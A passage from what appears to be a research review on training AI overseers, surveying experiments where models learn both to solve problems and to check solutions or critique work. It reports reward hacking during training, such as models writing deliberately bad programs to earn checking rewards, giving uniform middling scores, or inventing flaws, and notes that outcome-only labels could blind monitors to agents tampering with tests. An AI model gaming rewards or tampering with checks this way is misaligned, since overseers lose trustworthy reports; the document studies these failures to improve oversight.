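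Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the weights instead. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, with French making up from 10% to 90% of the training examples. The results traced a curve showing how much performance in one language the model had to give up to gain in the other. Gradient surgery and the other specialized methods all landed on that curve, so a fixed mix could have produced the same results. Xin and colleagues also tracked the weights for some of these methods, including gradient surgery, and in most runs the weights barely changed during training.

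Their test with Romanian is closer to the problem of rare misbehavior, since Romanian made up only 1.5% of the examples available for the French–Romanian pair. The two languages still competed on training loss, but on new sentences one fixed mix of about 30 to 70 was best for both. The specialized methods ended up near equal weights and did significantly worse. This is evidence against the idea that they are good regularizers, and it shows how much the choice of fixed weight can matter when one objective has little data.

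Xin and colleagues also found that testing only three widely spaced learning rates caused 6 to 7 times as much variation in results as changing the random seed. A method can therefore seem better across several seeds just because its learning rate happened to suit it. Computing a separate gradient for each task cut training speed by more than half. A model four times as deep trained at about the same reduced speed and improved the trade-off between the languages.

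### Interference in large language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that large language models still have these problems. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on four domains together performed worse than copies trained on each domain separately. The size of the gap depended strongly on the domain. The paper argues that gradients from a single step miss part of the problem and proposes tracking how successive updates change the model's token probabilities.

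*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that tasks interfere with each other much more in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model toward a fixed response, which takes large changes that overlap between tasks. Reinforcement learning compares attempts with the group's average, which cancels whatever their gradients have in common and leaves a smaller overlap with other tasks. By the one-step formula, a smaller overlap also means that the tasks can help each other less. *One Step, One Lead* shows that some interference can remain even when the overlap is smaller.

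Other studies have looked at where the conflict occurs. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measured it in two Llama models and found it strongest in the early layers. The sign conflict was 56–62% throughout training, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance from unrelated gradients. *CAMFT* (2026) instead found substantial conflict at all depths when it fine-tuned whole models on seven tasks. Most of that conflict came from a few pairs of tasks, which agrees with older evidence that interference depends on which tasks are paired.

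The location of gradient conflict matters for remedies because the dot product of two gradients over a whole model is the sum of the dot products over its parts, so strong agreement in one part can hide conflict in another. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) therefore applies gradient surgery to each module separately.

There is also more direct evidence that shared components cause interference. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the components that two tasks both relied on, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. In every model and task pair tested, performance on the second task was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing any part of a model limits how much it can forget, so a stronger test would compare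 this result with freezing an equal number of other components.

*RM-OPD* (2026), the newest experiment that resembles overseer training, trains reward models to write out their reasoning before judging responses. Reward models trained by reinforcement learning on several domains at once did consistently worse than models trained on one domain each. The paper attributes this to both conflict between domains and the sparse reward, which depends only on the final verdict and gives little information about how to reach it. All the objectives were forms of judging, so interference can evidently arise between judging objectives even without a separate problem-solving objective.

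The older findings mostly carry over. Joint training often does worse than separate training, and simple gradient measurements are still unreliable guides. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that the size of a task's gradient poorly predicted how much the model would gain from training on it. It is less certain whether carefully tuned fixed task weights would do as well as the newer remedies, because Xin and colleagues ran their tests on supervised training of much smaller models.

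### What this means for overseers

Researchers should test an overseer close in size to the one that developers will deploy, because a pilot on a small model could get even the direction of transfer wrong, as happened with edge detection and segmentation. They should also try several values of λ and tune the single-objective models as carefully as the jointly trained ones. They should train and compare the models rather than rely on the angle between the two gradients.

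These experiments can't be used to determine whether task skill and misbehavior detection help each other. In the image experiments of Standley and colleagues, both tasks used the same picture, and every picture had labels for both, which is rarely true of a solver and a monitor. Finding edges and translating sentences also don't involve judging what a user allowed.

Most of these studies also tested models on new examples of the same kind as their training data. A monitor has to catch tricks that weren't in its training data, and an objective that makes no difference on familiar tricks could still help or hurt on unfamiliar ones.

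## Experiments that train one model to solve problems and to check solutions

Several research groups have trained one language model both to solve problems and to check solutions. These experiments are much closer to training an overseer than the image and translation experiments are. They are also better evidence than correlations between solving and checking skill across existing models, which differ in far more than their training objectives. In all of them, the detection objective rewards recognizing ordinary errors, either wrong answers or faulty code, so the results are only indirect evidence about misbehavior.

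Chen and colleagues made the most complete comparison, training copies of the same models only to solve problems, only to check solutions, or to do both on one of three schedules.

### How the checking practice worked

The experiments used a set of about 17,000 math problems and instruction-following versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. At each step of training the model to check solutions, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems. A program labeled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and the researchers kept 128 of the 1,024 solutions for the model to judge.

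Chen and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Without this balance, most solutions would often be wrong early in training and right later, so the model could earn a high reward by always giving the same verdict. On balanced data, a constant verdict earns only half of the maximum reward. The researchers also spread the solutions over many problems and discarded any that were malformed or very long, or that had no clear final answer.

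The experiment excluded every problem on which all eight solutions were wrong, because such problems are usually too hard for the model to learn much from judging the solutions. In theory, though, checking practice could add the most on these problems, and the experiment can't show whether that benefit exists.

### Does solving practice improve checking?

Chen and colleagues tested how well their models check solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for the two models discussed earlier and for the smallest model.

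| Model size | Untrained | After solving practice | After checking practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The paper concludes that training a model to solve problems better does not make it equally better at checking solutions. The results for the two smaller models support this, but in the largest, with 7 billion parameters, training on solving alone produced almost all of the gain in checking. With only three model sizes and no repeated runs, we can't tell whether transfer from solving to checking grows with model size or whether the largest model's result is partly luck.

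Accuracy is also a crude measure here. Answering either "right" every time or "wrong" every time would score at least 50%, yet the smallest model scored below 50% both before and after practice at solving problems. Some of its 16.7-point gain from practice at checking solutions may come from losing a bias toward one verdict rather than getting better at finding mistakes.

In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran a different test, in which versions of Qwen2.5 without instruction training judged their own answers to math problems. At first sight, the pattern across model sizes is almost the reverse of the previous results. Training only on solving problems raised checking accuracy from 20.2% to 26.8% in the smallest model and from 25.3% to 35.8% in the middle one, but lowered it from 50.5% to 46.6% in the largest.

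These scores are hard to interpret because each model's answers determine how hard its own test is. A model's checking score equals its solving accuracy if it approves everything it writes, and 100% minus its solving accuracy if it rejects everything. The table compares solving accuracy and checking scores for the solving-only models and for models trained with FABSVer, which rewards solving and checking together.

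| Model size | Solving-only: solving | Solving-only: checking | FABSVer: solving | FABSVer: checking | FABSVer if it rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 35.8% | 33.9% | 77.0% | 66.1% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 73.7% | 55.9% |

After solving-only training, each model's checking score was within 5 points of its solving accuracy, as we would expect if it approved nearly every answer. The two smaller models' checking gains may therefore come from better answers, with no improvement in judgment. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model can't have been approving everything, since it solved only 17.5% of the problems but judged 50.5% of its answers correctly. Solving-only training probably made it less likely to reject its own answers.

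The FABSVer results also look less dramatic when compared with rejecting every answer. The smallest model's score of 79.8% is only about 6 points better than that baseline, while the largest model's lower score of 73.7% is about 18 points better. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions that is one of the five benchmarks, all three models did worse than they would have by rejecting everything. Separate figures for recall and false positives would show much more clearly how well these models detect errors.

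The two papers may not disagree about the 7-billion-parameter model, because practice at solving problems could help a model judge another system's work while making it overconfident about its own. This is only a possible explanation, since the papers also used different starting models and training problems. If it is correct, solving practice would help overseers that are separate from the systems they watch.

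In a newer experiment with larger models, *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained 30-billion-parameter agents to fix bugs in real software projects and to write tests that check the fixes. One version of the reinforcement learning rewarded only correct fixes. Another also rewarded tests that wrong fixes failed. The researchers then ran each agent's tests on the same collection of right and wrong fixes, which avoids the problem of models producing the material they are judged on.

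Before reinforcement learning, the agent's tests rejected 73.0% of the wrong fixes. Training with both rewards raised this to 87.4%, and the tests also accepted more of the correct fixes, so the agent had not simply become stricter. Rewarding only correct fixes produced about a third of the gain, which is the best evidence here that practice at solving can improve checking. It also shows that direct practice at checking adds much more. Even after training with both rewards, only 41.7% of the fixes that the agent's tests accepted were correct.

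### Why older experiments found clearer benefits

In earlier experiments with supervised fine-tuning, such as those of Cobbe and colleagues, practice at writing solutions helped verifiers more consistently. However, Cobbe and colleagues normally started each verifier from the weights of the model that wrote the solutions, so even the verifier trained only on verdicts had already practiced solving. Their comparison shows that continuing to practice solving during verdict training helps, but it doesn't measure the full effect of solving practice.

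Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers to give yes-or-no verdicts, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. On two word-manipulation tasks and grade-school math, they compared training only on checking (λ = 0) with training that also included solving (λ > 0), where λ is the weight on solving in the loss. Adding solving improved checking on every task, with and without written reasoning. By default they used λ = 1/3 for word manipulation and 1/4 for math, so checking had three or four times the weight of solving.

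Too much solving practice reduced checking performance. In tests of a 7-billion-parameter verifier for grade-school math, an intermediate weight on solving (λ = 1/4) worked well and larger weights did worse. Interference and dilution could each explain the decline.

Solution data may also help a verifier for reasons mostly unrelated to problem-solving skill. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a verifier judges solutions better when it can model the kind of text the solution writer produces. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large solution writer, and took this as a sign that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking thoroughly. In Zhang and colleagues' math experiments, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions. It was more capable than the verifiers, so they could learn from its correct work.

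Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts doesn't expose it to solutions from a stronger model. This may be why training Chen and colleagues' smaller models to solve problems did so little to improve their checking. If so, developers using task training to improve an overseer should choose examples written by the system it will oversee, or by a stronger one.

### Does checking practice improve solving?

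In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models trained only to check solutions solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve them. The table gives average accuracy over six math benchmarks, including for models trained on both objectives.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Checking only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
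| Mixed | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Staged | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Surprisingly, a model can match the results of solving practice without ever earning a reward for a correct solution. The table has no row for untrained models, though, so it doesn't show how much either kind of practice helped. Pan and colleagues list scores for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, which allow a rough comparison. It scored 73.8% on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, compared with 70.9% after solving practice and 74.7% after checking practice. On the harder AMC 2023 contest, it scored 50.6%, compared with 65.3% and 59.7%. The two papers sampled answers differently, so small differences mean little. Solving practice may have barely helped on MATH500, in which case matching it there was easy.

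Checking practice also made solutions much shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model that practiced checking used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, about a quarter of the 4,458 used by the one that practiced solving. Chen and colleagues think the model learned to notice errors when they occurred and stopped rechecking needlessly. To test this, they took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked models to continue from there. The model trained to check recovered significantly more often than the untrained one, while solving practice helped only marginally.

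Shorter answers can also raise accuracy by staying under the 10,240-token limit. The solving-only 7-billion-parameter model averaged 7,053 tokens on the AIME 2024 contest, so it probably hit the limit on some problems. The check-only model scored 19.4% on that contest, compared with 16.3% for the solving-only model, but it scored lower on AIME 2025, 11.7% to 18.1%. Longer reasoning may have helped on some hard problems.

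The smallest model's verdicts helped it choose among its own answers when it had been trained only to check solutions. Chen and colleagues had the model answer each problem many times and picked the final answer by majority vote, both with and without using its verdicts. On MATH500, using the verdicts raised the check-only model's accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% but lowered the solving-only model's from 54.2% to 53.0%. The check-only model also gained on two of the other three benchmarks in this test. The gains are small, but they suggest that a model needs practice at checking before its verdicts are worth using.

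*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification? (2026)* reports that agents that run commands on a computer almost always check their work but miss many wrong solutions, and repair only about half of the errors they find. The paper trains smaller models to imitate how a stronger model checks and repairs the smaller models' own attempts. In three Qwen3.5 models, this improved task success more than training them to imitate the stronger model's complete runs. It also avoided most of the damage that imitating complete runs caused on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. But the training covered both checking and repairing, so we can't credit the whole gain to better detection.

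Zhang and colleagues found a benefit in supervised training too. Adding checking examples with written reasoning made a model more likely to produce at least one correct solution in several attempts than training only on correct solutions did. The gain was larger on the word tasks, where a program wrote error-free explanations for the training examples, than in math, where a language model wrote them and sometimes made mistakes, so the quality of the explanations may matter as much as the verdicts.

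### Mixed, staged and alternating practice

Chen and colleagues trained each model for 1,000 steps in total. In staged training, the first 400 steps were for checking solutions and the other 600 were for solving problems.

Mixing solving and checking in training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 1.7 points compared with solving-only training, while alternating between them raised it by 1.4 points. The loss from mixing came mostly from AMC 2023, where accuracy fell from 65.3% to 59.2%, and AIME 2025, where it fell from 18.1% to 9.8%. On the other four benchmarks, mixing raised average accuracy by about 1 point.

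AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so gaining or losing one of them on every attempt changes the six-benchmark average by about 0.56 points. Losing three problems this way would be enough to produce the whole loss from mixing. Chen and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the difference between mixing and alternating could be partly chance. Alternating beat mixing at all three sizes, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the difference is real.

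The one-step formula from multi-task theory predicts little difference between these schedules, because small steps on alternating objectives add up to nearly the same movement as steps on both at once. A difference might still come from the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, because common optimizers rescale each update to a similar size. Even weak checking gradients would then move the weights by a normal amount in a separate checking phase, but stronger solving gradients could outweigh them in a mixed step. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that solving dominates training in earlier methods that mix the objectives.

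Staged training included only 600 steps of solving practice, yet it beat 1,000 steps of solving in the two smaller models and nearly matched it in the largest. Spending 400 steps on checking therefore reduced solving accuracy little or not at all. Each checking step takes more compute, however, because the model must write solutions and then judge them. The ability to check may also fade under staged training, since these models finished with solving alone, whereas Xi and colleagues kept a verdict reward to the end. The comparison of schedules covers only solving accuracy, so we don't know which schedule produced the best checker.

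Adding solving practice did not always help. In the 3-billion-parameter model, training on checking alone gave 29.5%, slightly more than any schedule that included solving. Alternating between solving and checking beat checking alone by 1.0 point in the smallest model and 1.9 points in the largest.

Other experiments suggest that mixing the two tasks is not harmful in itself. Pan and colleagues list results for RISE, an earlier method that trains solving and checking together using separate prompts. It beat solving-only training by 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 points at the three model sizes, with the largest model gaining the most.

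In Pan and colleagues' own method, FABSVer, the model gives its solution and verdict in a single response, which cut training time to 51–71% of RISE's. FABSVer beat solving-only training by 2.6, 1.4 and 2.4 points, but not all of this gain came from the checking reward. Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for drifting from a reference copy, and Pan and colleagues periodically replaced that copy with the current model. Without these replacements, the gains were 1.6, 0.8 and 0.9 points. The two smaller models were also first trained briefly on correct solutions from the 7-billion-parameter model, which could account for part of their improvement.

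The largest gains from combining the two objectives come from programming. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 24,000 coding problems, giving solving and checking equal weight. The model judged solutions in pairs and scored each one from 1 to 10. The jointly trained model wrote four solutions and made four judgments per problem, while a model trained only to solve wrote eight solutions, so both used eight responses.

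The jointly trained model solved more problems on its first attempt than the solving-only model, although it trained on half as many solutions. It gained 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, and 8.7 points on CodeContests, a similar set. Training the solving-only model for longer with fewer solutions per problem did not close the gap.

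It is less clear how much joint training improved the model's checking. Singh and colleagues measured checking by having each model choose the best of 16 solutions it had written. On the first version of LiveCodeBench, the jointly trained model led by 3.6 points when both models selected this way and by 2.9 points without selection, so most of its advantage may come from writing better solutions.

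Judging solutions in pairs also worked better than scoring them one at a time. On the same benchmark, the model trained and tested on pairs reached 53.9%, compared with 47.4% for one trained and tested on single solutions. When a model scores solutions one at a time, the scores tend to cluster near the maximum. On one problem, an untrained model gave the maximum score to 12 of 16 solutions, although only four were correct. Overseers that score one piece of work at a time may have the same difficulty.

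### Keeping the checker up to date

As a solver improves, its mistakes change, so a checker trained on its old mistakes can become less accurate. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap (2026)* compares joint training on solving and checking to training a solver with a frozen checker. The frozen checker's rate of wrong verdicts rose during training. Joint training reduced wrong verdicts and gave better solving results on all five benchmarks.

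A frozen checker doesn't get worse at judging any particular solution, so the growing error rate must come from changes in the solutions it sees. A fixed test set would not reveal this problem. Singh and colleagues found a related effect. A model they trained to judge solutions collected before training began did worse on all three coding benchmarks than a model trained to judge its own latest solutions.

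Fresh examples are therefore useful even when separate models do the solving and checking. These experiments don't show that the solver and checker must share weights, because a developer could also update a separate checker using the solver's latest work.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

Adding a checking reward can hurt solving in ways other than gradient conflict, because the solver's output becomes the checker's training data. Singh and colleagues describe a model that began to write empty or obviously wrong programs. These were easy to reject, so the model earned high checking rewards while its solving got worse. To prevent this, they trained only on pairs that included at least one correct solution. Chen and colleagues' balancing rule gives similar protection because half of each batch must be correct solutions, which a model that writes only bad ones can't supply.

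In a second failure, the model learned to give every solution a middling score. The original reward was 1 − |v − y|, where v is the model's score for a solution, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A score of 0.5 therefore earned 0.5 whether or not the solution was correct. Singh and colleagues then gave the reward only when v was within 0.2 of y, so the model had to give a score near 0 or 1 to earn anything.

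FABSVer had a milder version of the problem. Early in training, the model labeled nearly all its answers correct, and its checking reward rose simply because its answers were improving. It started learning to recognize its mistakes only when that improvement slowed. Balanced data would have removed this shortcut from the start.

The size of the rewards also affects when a model should approve an answer. FABSVer gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution with a correct verdict, 0.5 for a correct solution with a wrong verdict, 0.25 for a wrong solution with a correct verdict, and 0 if both are wrong. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is p for approving it and 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.25p, for rejecting it. Approving gives the higher expected reward whenever p is above 1/3. The reward therefore encourages the model to approve some answers that it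 thinks are probably wrong, which would be a bad rule for most detectors.

The checking reward used by Mohsin and colleagues has the opposite risk, because a test that rejects every fix catches all the wrong ones. The reward is the share of wrong fixes that a test catches, plus 0.5 if it catches them all. It loses 0.5 if the test accepts the agent's own wrong fix, or 0.25 if the test rejects the agent's own correct fix. By this formula alone, a test that rejected every fix would score at least 1.25 out of a possible 1.5. The agents don't seem to have exploited this, since their tests also accepted more of the correct fixes after training. A larger penalty for false rejections would make the reward safer for training a detector that has to avoid over-flagging.

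### From wrong answers to misbehavior

Most of these experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and trained them on mathematics or short programs. Chen and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold for larger models or in areas such as planning. Mohsin and colleagues used 30-billion-parameter coding agents, which are closer to the systems that developers want to oversee but still far smaller than the leading models.

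Detection labels were also unusually easy to produce, because a program could compare each answer with a reference or run tests on the code. Every attempt at a problem therefore gave the checker a new labeled example. No such program exists for most misbehavior. A developer could copy the balanced batches and alternating schedule, but would still have to find enough examples of misbehavior to fill half of each batch.

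The labels in these experiments depend only on the result, so a checker would be rewarded for approving a correct program even if an agent had tampered with the tests. Such training could make an overseer better at finding errors while teaching it to ignore misconduct that leaves the answer correct. None of these experiments tests for this.

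## Experiments on critics: useful feedback and correct verdicts

Training can reward a critic for correct verdicts, which is a detection objective, and for feedback that leads to better work, which is a task objective. This makes critics well suited to testing how the two objectives interact. The critics in these experiments looked for ordinary errors, such as wrong answers, faulty proofs and buggy code.

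In the most informative experiment, by Xi and colleagues, an actor revises its answers to math problems after reading a critic's comments. In the main runs, both models start from the same version of Qwen2.5, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, but have separate weights. The researchers trained the actor to follow critiques and then froze it, so later changes in the revised answers come from changes in the critic.

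### Why rewarding revisions was not enough

The obvious way to train a critic to give useful feedback is to reward it when the revised answer is right. Xi and colleagues tried three versions of this reward on grade-school math with the 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the critic's reward for each outcome.

| Reward | Wrong answer fixed | Wrong answer stays wrong | Right answer kept | Right answer spoiled |
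|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Correction bonus | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Rewarding the critic for correct revised answers, or for the change in correctness, made it too cautious. The actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but got little better at fixing wrong answers. The correction bonus made the critic too aggressive, so the actor fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. Each of the three rewards improved the critic's verdicts on either right or wrong answers and worsened them on the other.

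A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so it can only approve everything or urge the actor to revise everything. Suppose also that 66 of every 100 answers are right, about the actor's accuracy on these problems, and that urging revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones. Revising everything then fixes 6.8 answers and spoils 13.2. If the reward is for correct revised answers, urging revision loses the critic 6.4 points, so it learns to approve everything. With the correction bonus, the fixes add 6.8 points and the spoiled answers subtract only 2.6, so it learns to urge revision every time.

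The change-in-correctness reward equals the reward for a correct revised answer, minus one point if the original answer was right. The critic cannot influence the original answer, so both rewards favor the same behavior.

Any of these rewards would be higher for a critic that could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but they provide only a weak signal for learning to do so. The critic gets no reward for correctly rejecting an answer if the actor then fails to fix it, and no penalty for wrongly rejecting an answer if the actor keeps it anyway.

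Changing the weights can make a model more cautious or more aggressive, but it doesn't solve this problem because a correct verdict still earns no direct credit. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to reconsider their answers to scientific problems, gives 1 point for fixing a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. It deducts 1 point for changing a right answer to a wrong one and 0.1 for leaving a wrong answer wrong. This last penalty is small and is meant to keep the model from learning to change answers blindly. In the example above, urging revision on everything would be even less attractive under these weights, gaining about 7.5 points and losing about 21.1.

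### Rewarding the verdict directly

Xi and colleagues' solution, Critique-RL, has two stages of 500 steps each. In the first, the critic judges each step of the answer and then the answer as a whole. It earns 1 point if its final verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever the actor does next. In the second stage, the critic maximizes

(revised answer correct) + β₁ (verdict correct) − β₂ (distance from the first-stage critic)

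The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. Penalizing it discourages the critic from drifting from what it learned in the first stage.

The table compares 3-billion-parameter critics on MATH, a set of competition problems. CTRL is the stronger of two baselines that use reinforcement learning with rewards based only on the revised answer.

| Critic | Discrimination accuracy | Accuracy of revised answers |
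|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 36.9% |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Critique-RL | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Since 63.1% of the actor's original answers were wrong, a critic that rejected everything would have the same discrimination accuracy. CTRL is only about 6 points better than that, while Critique-RL is almost 20 points better. CTRL's feedback can still be useful. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced it, a CTRL critic raised the share of competitive programming problems solved from 7.88% to 11.76%.

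Critique-RL beats CTRL by 13.5 points in discrimination accuracy but by only 2.5 points in the accuracy of revised answers. With the 7-billion-parameter models, the leads are 13.8 and 4.5 points. Learning that an answer is wrong helps only if the actor can then find the right one. In one of Xi and colleagues' examples, a critic from the first stage correctly rejected an answer but gave poor advice, and the actor's revision was also wrong.

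### What each reward contributed

To separate the effects of the two rewards, Xi and colleagues trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter critic with parts of the method removed. They tested these on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Training | Verdicts, MATH | Verdicts, AQuA | Revised answers, MATH | Revised answers, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example critiques only | 66.5% | 62.0% | 44.2% | 46.5% |
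| Verdict stage only | 78.7% | 68.2% | 45.9% | 54.7% |
| Second stage only, with both rewards | 79.7% | 66.5% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 69.9% | 48.6% | 56.7% |
| Both stages, without protection for verdicts in the second | 77.7% | 61.6% | 47.3% | 53.5% |

In the last row, the second stage had neither the verdict reward nor the constraint that keeps the critic close to its first-stage version. Training for useful feedback then erased everything the critic had learned about verdicts on AQuA, but lowered its MATH score by only 1 point. This is some evidence that the objectives can interfere. However, AQuA's test set has only 254 questions, so the 6.6-point drop from the verdict-only critic is about 17 verdicts. Both protections were also removed together, so we don't know which one matters more.

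With both protections, the second stage raised discrimination accuracy by 4.1 points on MATH and 1.7 on AQuA. Learning to give useful feedback may have made the critic a better judge, but the second stage also rewarded it for correct verdicts for another 500 steps, which could explain the gain. More training on verdicts alone might not have added much, since discrimination accuracy on MATH had risen by only 0.5 points in the last 100 steps of the first stage. A comparison with a verdict-only critic trained for 1,000 steps would have settled whether the feedback training caused the gain.

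The fairest comparison is between the verdict stage alone and the second stage alone, because each lasted 500 steps. Adding the reward for useful feedback raised discrimination accuracy by 1.0 point on MATH and lowered it by 1.7 points on AQuA. These differences may be noise, because both measures fell by more than a point in a test on grade-school math when Xi and colleagues changed β₁ from 0.9 to 0.88 or 0.92, which should hardly matter. On this evidence, the task objective neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt detection when the critic trained on both objectives from the start.

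The weight on verdicts, β₁, is also uncertain, because the paper's main setup gives it as 0.2 and its appendix gives 0.9. If 0.2 is correct, a fairly weak verdict reward, together with the constraint, is enough to protect detection.

Another test by Xi and colleagues gives better evidence that learning to give correct verdicts improves feedback. They told the system which original answers were wrong, so the critic only had to give advice. Critique-RL still produced better revised answers than the baselines, presumably because a critic that has learned to locate errors can give better advice on fixing them.

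### Critics that approve too much

The improvement in verdict accuracy carried over only partly to unfamiliar problems. Xi and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter critics on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions in mathematics, science and finance, using a reasoning model from DeepSeek as the actor. Discrimination accuracy was 21.3% for CTRL and 51.1% for Critique-RL. Only 21.6% of the actor's original answers were right, so CTRL's score is what we would expect from a critic that approved nearly everything. Critique-RL's score, which the paper describes as doubling the performance of the baselines, is below the 78.4% that a critic would have scored by rejecting everything.

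The actor's accuracy nevertheless rose from 21.6% to 29.0% with CTRL's critiques, close to the 30.4% it reached with Critique-RL's. The actor may have benefited simply from a second attempt. Accuracy after revision is therefore a poor substitute for directly measuring whether the critic's verdicts are correct.

Models that judge their own work can have the same bias toward approval. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains one model to solve math problems and criticize its reasoning as it goes. After supervised fine-tuning, the model correctly judged 98.8% of its right answers but only 11.4% of its wrong ones. After reinforcement learning, the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, which is low if either one is low, was 56.1% with a reward for accurate critiques and 34.3% without it. When the model judged individual steps, the critique reward raised the share of wrong steps it caught from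 31.6% to 57.3%.

These critics needed to reject more work. A detection objective can teach a critic to do so, but it can also make the critic reject too much, especially if the critic is rewarded for finding faults and not penalized for inventing them.

### The trade-off between real and invented bugs

OpenAI ran into this problem with CriticGPT, an early critic that wrote comments on code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of each program, and a reward model trained on their rankings supplied the critic's reward. Although the contractors planted these bugs deliberately, CriticGPT only had to find faults in the code, not judge anyone's conduct.

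Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented bug. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. A test that measured only recall would therefore have favored the models that invented the most bugs.

Training still improved on this trade-off. McAleese and colleagues found that, on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Compared with the production version of ChatGPT, which had more training, CriticGPT was more precise but could be less thorough. Its precision probably benefited from how contractors were instructed to rate critiques, with high ratings for accurate, concise ones without nitpicks.

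McAleese and colleagues also found a way to adjust the balance without retraining. Their search procedure makes the critic quote further passages from the program and comment on each. From 28 candidate critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which report more real bugs and more nonexistent ones. Critiques averaged two to five quoted passages, depending on the setting. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training other models, because a proper comparison would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each.

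On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. But human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, and McAleese and colleagues call CriticGPT's rate of these "still quite high". When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments instead of writing their own, the critiques had fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT's alone and were about as thorough.

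The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a human reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer judged it serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT was clearly useful here, but about three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating. Some of those reports may have identified real but minor problems.

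CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which suggests that an overseer trained on planted misbehavior could learn to ignore kinds that its developers did not plant. McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to give only a verdict on whether someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics that wrote comments still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model trained only to give verdicts may therefore miss problems that a similar model can find when it has to describe them.

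### Checking whether flagged problems are real

A critic can reach the right verdict and still invent the reasons for it. Shao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained the proof verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2. The reward for its score s′ was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the score given by a mathematician. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could earn full reward by giving it 0, even if the problems it listed did not exist.

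They added a second check, called meta-verification. Mathematicians rated the verifier's analyses by whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a separate model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, and changed the verifier's reward to

(correct format) × (score accuracy) × (quality of the analysis)

Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis with a quality rating of 0 gets no reward even if its score is right. If the terms were added, the verifier could invent problems and still get part of the reward.

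The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality figures come from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get higher ratings from it. Independent ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence that the verifier invented fewer problems.

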